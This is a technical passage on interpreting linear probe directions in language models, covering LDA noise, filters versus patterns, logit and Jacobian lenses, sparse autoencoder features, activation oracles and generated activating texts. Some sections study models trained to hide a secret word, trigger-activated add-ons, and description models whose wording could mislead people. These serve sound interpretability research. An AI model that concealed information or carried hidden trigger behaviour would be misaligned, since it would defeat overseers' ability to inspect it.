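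Small variances are particularly troublesome for linear discriminant analysis, because it divides by them. Take 500 examples in each class and two uncorrelated entries. Within each class, the first has a standard deviation of 1, and its class means differ by 2. The second has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the classes, but by chance its class means will typically differ by about 0.01·√(2/500), or 0.0006. The weights are then

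2/1² = 2 and 0.0006/0.01² ≈ 6

The irrelevant entry gets about three times the weight of the relevant one, though it hardly affects any score. It would matter a great deal for steering, because adding a vector of length 1 along w would move that entry by about 95 of its usual standard deviations.

This noise is one reason the ordinary cosine can be misleading. Ying and colleagues simulated five kinds of data and found that the ordinary cosine's R² for predicting transfer fell as low as 0.01, while the covariance-weighted cosine's R² was always at least 0.95.

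The pattern is much more stable than the weight vector. If the hidden states don't vary along u, then Σu = 0 and Σ(w + cu) = Σw, so all weight vectors that give the same scores on the data have the same pattern. In the example with 500 examples per class, multiplying by the variances shrinks the irrelevant entry to almost zero.

But a stable pattern can differ from what the model uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example like Jiang's, in which the hidden state stores one value twice. The probe reads the first copy, while the model uses only the second. The pattern is (1,1), and moving the hidden state along it changes the output. The same would happen if the model used only the first copy, so the pattern can't show which copy the model uses.

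Guo and colleagues measured this kind of gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For each direction they took from sparse autoencoders, they fitted a line predicting the log-probability of the correct answer from the hidden state's position along that direction. Then they used gradients to calculate how much the log-probability would change if the hidden state moved slightly, and only along that direction. Across 756 combinations of direction and task, the median effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the line's slope, depending on the model.

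The gap arises partly because the slope for a direction also includes the effects of everything that varies along with it. It also arises because the model's response is curved, so a line fitted across prompts differs from the local slope. Guo and colleagues had only 3 to 11 prompts per group, which makes the slopes noisy, but their checks for sampling noise supported the same conclusion.

### When a direction is a sum

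A probe's direction may also combine several features, none of which matches the label. Suppose a hidden state has one entry that is 1 for red objects and another that is 1 for triangles. A probe for "red triangle" can add them:

| Object | Hidden state | Score with w = (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| red triangle | (1,1) | 2 |
| red square | (1,0) | 1 |
| blue triangle | (0,1) | 1 |
| blue square | (0,0) | 0 |

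A cut-off of 1.5 classifies every object correctly, though the hidden state has no separate feature for red triangles.

Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) describes a code for coloured shapes that has a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe can read "red" from this code by giving a weight of 1 to every neuron for a red shape, but Olah thinks the code still shouldn't count as having a "red" feature.

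If the neurons are visible, the number of nonzero weights in a probe gives some indication of whether it detects one feature or a combination of several, but it is not reliable. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They suggest that a model would probably represent a living female soccer player by combining such neurons with one for soccer. A probe would then do badly with one neuron and well with three. Superposition could produce the same result, since a model may spread a single feature over several neurons that also respond to other things.

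Researchers can identify one kind of combination by checking which neurons are active together. If a model has a separate neuron for each type of athlete, a probe for "athlete" has to add them up, but only one is active for any given person. This check doesn't help with the soccer player, because all three neurons should be active at once, as they would be under superposition. In the residual stream, even counting nonzero weights helps little, because a rotation can spread one nonzero weight over all the entries.

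Testing other labels can be more informative. If the model has a feature for each combination of colour and shape, a probe can detect "red triangle or blue square" by giving those two features a weight of 1 and the others 0. The probe fails if the model has only the two features in the table, for the same reason that a linear probe couldn't read the colour of an Othello disc. Leaving a shape out of the probe's training data also helps. If the model has a general feature for red, a probe trained on triangles and squares should recognise a red circle. If each combination has its own neuron, the probe has had no chance to learn a weight for the red circle's neuron.

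If a model represents two objects by adding the vectors for their features, it can't tell a red triangle beside a blue square from a blue triangle beside a red square, because both give the same sum. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses one possible solution, "ID" vectors that link items by reference instead of describing them. Such a vector may have no meaning in terms of the model's inputs or outputs. If the red object always came first in the probe's training data, a probe for "red" might learn an ID for the first object, and its weights would not reveal the mistake.

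### Where the label comes from

Suppose every favourable review in a sample is long and every hostile one is short. A researcher who labels the reviews by sentiment and another who labels them by length will assign the same labels, and if they use the same method, they will get the same weight vector w. The calculation doesn't use the names "sentiment" or "length", so nobody could tell from w which name is right.

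Converting the filter to a pattern doesn't solve this problem, and may obscure the fact that a probe has learned the right property. Suppose one entry of the hidden state records sentiment and another records length. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 0) responds only to sentiment, but its pattern is (1, 0.5) because longer reviews tend to be more favourable in this sample. Someone looking at the pattern might wrongly conclude that the probe partly tracks length.

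To find out which property a direction tracks, researchers need examples that have one of the correlated properties without the others. Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find neurons that responded to athletes in particular sports, then calculated each neuron's average activity for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, not just to its athletes, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

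## Can a probe direction be given a meaning in words?

Several methods turn a direction into something people can read, such as a list of tokens, a set of labelled features, a description or a passage of text. Most of them produce output for any vector, even a random one, so researchers also need a way to check the output.

### The logit lens

A language model's output layer scores each token y by taking the dot product of the token's vector γ(y) and the final hidden state. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this step to vectors from earlier layers. For a direction v, it computes γ(y)·v for every token and returns the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.

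The scores show what adding v to the final hidden state would do. They are a rougher guide to a direction from layer 10, because the method skips all the layers in between. The logit lens also suits patterns better than filters. Suppose the six hidden states from the first section came from a model's last layer, and its output layer had these vectors for four words:

| Word | Output vector | Score with (1,0), the pattern | Score with (1,−1), the probe's weights |
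|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2,0) | 2 | 2 |
| bad | (−2,0) | −2 | −2 |
| short | (0,−2) | 0 | 2 |
| long | (0,2) | 0 | −2 |

Ranking words by the pattern puts "good" alone at the top, while ranking them by the probe's weights ties it with "short". A real probe has thousands of weights, and all of them affect the ranking, including those that only reflect noise.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to probes for important reasoning steps. They took solutions to maths problems from five reasoning models, removed steps for as long as the model could still reach the correct answer, and counted the remaining steps as important. Their main probe distinguished important steps from removable ones with about 80% accuracy, while a separate language model that read the same text reached at most 60%.

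The main probe was a small neural network, which has no single direction, so the researchers applied the logit lens to a linear version with one weight vector per layer. The top tokens included "aea", "agua" and ".cool" at layer 0, and "accommodating", "_logic" and "circul" at layer 11. They found nothing meaningful for any model, data set or layer, and suggest that the probes don't rely on directions that correspond to readable vocabulary.

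That may be true, but the same result could also come from noise in the weights, the skipped layers, or the lack of any token that means "the solution fails without this step". Repeating the test with the difference of means, which contains much less of that noise, would help check whether noise is the cause.

The logit lens often fails even on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are directions learned in the hope that they will be interpretable. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng counted an SAE feature as readable if its ten top tokens were similar in spelling and in their vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One readable feature in Gemma-2-9B returned "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged over layers, 24% of features were readable in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures depend heavily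 on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in one layer, so at most about half of that layer's features could be readable.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. When Liu and Deng multiplied the features by the vectors that tokens start with, instead of the output vectors, the results were good for early layers and poor for later ones. The starting vectors may therefore work better for a probe on an early layer. They show which words the probe would score highly before the model has processed them.

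When the tokens form a coherent group, they give some information about the feature's effect. Liu and Deng deleted readable features while the model ran and compared the results with those of deleting unreadable features of matched size. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, deleting the readable feature changed the score of its top token more.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) replaces the skipped layers with an average of what those layers do. A small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final hidden states at that token and at later ones, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final hidden state per unit of change in entry j at layer ℓ.

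The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over the positions t where the change could happen and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Leaving out the usual rescaling, the score of token y for a direction v is then

γ(y)·(J_ℓ v)

If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

The average matters because the effect of a direction depends on the prompt. Suppose that moving the hidden state along some direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of ten prompts. It raises the score of "Paris" by 5 in the one prompt that asks for a capital city and doesn't change it in the others. The average increases are 1 for "France" and 0.5 for "Paris", so the lens ranks "France" first, although the largest single increase was for "Paris".

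Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used the lens on whole hidden states. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens returned "halfway" and "done" at some points, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

The method finds only what a direction makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers report that most of the model's features lie outside the part of the hidden state that a few lens vectors can express. When they suppressed that part, the model could still parse its input and write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. A probe for parse trees may therefore read information that the lens cannot put into words, but the lens would still return its ten best tokens.

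Each lens vector also corresponds to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may show up only in fragments, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Averaging can also hide effects, since a direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half scores zero for that word.

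### Splitting a direction into features

An SAE rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + constant

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and most of the strengths z_i are zero for any given token. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is strongest and have a language model summarise what those texts have in common.

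To describe a probe with these labels, researchers can look for a few feature directions that add up to w. They can also train a new probe on the strengths z_i, so that each of its weights belongs to a labelled feature.

A probe direction can sometimes be written as more than one combination of feature directions, so it can have more than one description. In the earlier example of superposition, three feature directions lay 120 degrees apart in a plane, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. The direction (1,0) is then both v₁ and −v₂ − v₃. If the features stood for cats, dogs and birds, one could describe the same probe as detecting cats or as detecting the absence of dogs and birds. Researchers usually prefer the description with fewer features, but the probe direction is equally consistent with both.

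If SAE features were the units a model works in, probes trained on them should do better than ordinary probes, at least when training labels are scarce or the test data are unfamiliar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, found no consistent advantage. This result weakens the case for treating the features as the real components of a probe's direction, though the verbal labels given to the features may still be accurate.

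The features that best track a property may also have little effect on the model's output. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that a statistical importance measure ranked first for this kind of task barely changed that probability, while deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but the general pattern was similar. When deleting a feature had some effect, a probe fitted to the feature correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for gradients.

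The probes do worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because they read only the last token. If a feature is active only at earlier tokens, such a probe predicts no change. A label such as "Turkish language" may correctly describe when a feature is active but be of little use for predicting what the feature does.

### Building a probe from parts with known meanings

All of these methods start with a direction and look for words to describe it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, instead built probe weights from vectors whose meanings they had assigned in advance.

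They used a tensor product representation, which describes a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "actor" and "chef", in roles, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has a vector. To combine a filler f with a role r, one makes a table with f_i·r_j in row i and column j. The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs represents the sentence.

Suppose "actor" is (1,0), "chef" is (0,1), the subject role is (1,0) and the object role is (0,1). Leaving out the verb, the tables for two sentences have these columns:

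| Sentence | First column | Second column | Plain sum of the word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| The chef will see the actor | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |

The plain sum can't distinguish the sentences, for the same reason that adding up the features of two coloured shapes doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. The table is different for each sentence, and its first column gives the subject.

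Zhang and McCoy applied this to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors and a linear map to approximate the model's hidden state at the full stop as closely as possible. The fit accounted for over 60% of the variance in three open models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

To get a probe for the subject, they undid the linear map, picked out the subject's column and compared it with each occupation's vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one set of probe weights. These constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. In a separate experiment on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, the constructed probes tended to do worse at the same positions as the trained probes.

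Each weight vector in such a probe has, by construction, a meaning made up of parts. The weights for "the subject is a chef" and "the object is a chef" share the vector for "chef" and differ only in the role. Training two separate probes would not reveal this connection.

But the researchers had to specify the fillers and roles for every training sentence, which is the same information a probe gets from its labels. They also used very regular sentences, where they already knew what there was to represent. And equal accuracy doesn't show that the trained probes have the same weights.

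They have some evidence that the structure affects the models' output. They used the fitted vectors to predict how the hidden state changes when one occupation replaces another, and inserted the prediction during a run. Across layers and tokens, the effect on the output correlated at over 0.999 with the effect of inserting a real hidden state.

### Models trained to answer questions about vectors

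Token lists leave the interpretation to the researcher. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read a vector and answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the vector into a prompt that contains a placeholder and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, they change the hidden state at the placeholder to

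h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h. This lets the oracle accept hidden states, differences between them or SAE features without adjustment, but it discards the length of v.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples, starting from a copy of the model whose hidden states it would read. In some examples, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the model had received. In others, it classified the text that produced a vector or predicted the words before or after it. Seven existing classification data sets supplied yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement is true. For these questions, the oracle learned from the same kind of labels as a probe, so it can pick up the same accidental cues.

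A harder test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle had to name the word from hidden states recorded while the model avoided answering a question about it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

An oracle's answer gives little indication of whether it is right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task, which were right on 17% to 65% of samples. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the oracles gave uninformative numbers. One oracle's average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and it gave a rating of 100 both for a correct answer, "blue", and for an incorrect one.

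Repeating the question worked better. Torrielli and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. In that example, the confidence was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. Accuracy also depended on the layer. One oracle was right 6% of the time with hidden states from halfway through the model, but 41% of the time with those from three quarters of the way through.

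### Descriptions that must recover the vector

The natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no written questions and answers. One language model describes a vector in words, and a second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The reward measures whether the second model can reconstruct the vector from the description, not whether the description is true. Suppose a hidden state represents a letter and a dead soldier, but the description mentions only a widow reading a letter. The second model may infer the dead soldier from its general knowledge and reconstruct the vector well. The two models could also settle on wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads people.

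De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder of this kind to Qwen3.6-27B in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. Its reconstructions from the descriptions accounted for, at best, about 75% of the variance in new hidden states.

They also note a dispute about all such readers, citing work by Millicent Li and colleagues and by Bauer and colleagues. A description may reflect what the reader learned in training rather than what the vector contains. For example, a reader that detects only "France" in a vector may also mention Paris, the euro and wine. These are all sensible associations, but a researcher can't tell which of them the model represented.

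The secret-word test partly addresses this objection, because the word appears nowhere in the text and a reader can't succeed just by working out what the text was about. Success shows that a reader can recover information from a vector, but not that every detail in its description came from the vector. Most of the answers in Karvonen and colleagues' test were also wrong. To check a description of a probe, a researcher could have the reader describe random directions, or probes trained on shuffled labels. If those descriptions sound just as specific, the description of the real probe deserves little trust.

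### Text that activates the direction

Researchers can also show what activates a direction by giving examples. The traditional method is to search a large collection of text for the passages whose hidden states align most closely with the direction. But the collection may not contain any text that activates the direction strongly, and a passage may activate it strongly for an incidental reason.

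De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write the examples. The copy receives a direction v, much as an activation oracle does, and produces a text x. The original model then reads the text, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between v and any of the hidden states at layer 42:

s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, h_t(x))

The copy first learned from eight million pairs, each containing a direction and a text. Half of the directions were hidden states, paired with the text that had produced them, and half came from SAE features, paired with passages that activate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the copy for texts with high scores, and neither stage required human labels.

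Anyone with the original model can check the result by running the model on the text. A low score also gives some indication that the method has failed. For hidden states from new documents, a single generated text reached an average cosine of 0.76 after the researchers subtracted the average hidden state. For random directions, the average was about 0.05, though it was measured slightly differently.

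To test whether the texts reveal a direction's meaning, De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors for 334 concepts. Each was a difference of means between 48 texts that express a concept and 48 that don't. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw eight outputs from one method and had to choose the right concept from ten. For the Jacobian lens, it saw a short summary of the top ten tokens. They repeated the test with 119 vectors trained to shift a model towards particular behaviours:

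| What the judge saw | Difference of means, 334 concepts | Trained vectors, 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to activate the direction | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Autoencoder descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Passages from a search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Real texts that express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Texts from the model before training | 19.5% | 13.2% |

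The generated texts and the autoencoder descriptions performed too similarly to rank, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues call them comparable. Both clearly outperformed the Jacobian lens and the search. The generated texts were much shorter, averaging 49 tokens compared with 194 for the descriptions, and the judge chose correctly 93.7% of the time when given just one of them.

A high-scoring text can still give a misleading or incomplete picture of a direction. The method tends to produce similar examples for the same direction. When a language model described SAE features from these examples, its descriptions covered 38% of the new passages that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from the search. For about 11% of SAE features, eight attempts typically produced no text that activated the feature. These failures were more common for features that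 depend on position, such as being inside a list or table, than for features about a topic.

### Choosing, naming and reading probe weights

Choosing a concept from a list is much easier than naming it. If the other nine options on a list concern unrelated subjects, a text vaguely about food is enough to pick out "baking bread". Torrielli and colleagues found that one oracle was more than twice as accurate when they scored 20 candidate words directly as when they let it answer freely. A researcher who suspects that a probe detects length instead of sentiment can put both on the list, but the list can't include an explanation that nobody has thought of.

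De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran a test closer to naming. They took 102 short passages, each about a concept it never mentions, such as war, and gave each method the hidden state at the final full stop. For 28% of the passages, at least one of eight generated texts contained the missing word. The figure was 48% for the autoencoder descriptions, perhaps partly because they are longer, and 11% for the Jacobian lens. Some of the drop may be because this test used hidden states rather than steering vectors.

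The other limit is that neither set of steering vectors contained the weights of a logistic regression probe. A difference of means is a pattern, so it should be easier to match with real hidden states than those weights, which are a filter.

One of their experiments did involve vectors that work as probes. They trained 48 small add-ons for the model, each of which makes it produce certain words after a trigger. Each add-on has one vector that detects the trigger in the hidden state and another that determines what the model writes. The trigger was a theme, such as Norway or violins, for 32 of the add-ons and a three-digit code for the other 16.

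Given the detecting vector, the text generator named the theme in 69% of its texts, counting whichever sign of the vector worked better. It never named the code, yet the add-ons for codes responded to the right code in 95.3% of new prompts and to other codes in only 0.1%. A vector can therefore detect something reliably even when this method can't put it into words.

For logistic regression, a researcher could convert the weights, which are a filter, to a pattern and compare the texts generated from each. The original probe can then score those texts and edited versions of them. For example, if the direction from a film-review probe generates a long, enthusiastic review, the researcher can shorten the review or make it hostile and see which change lowers the probe's score more.
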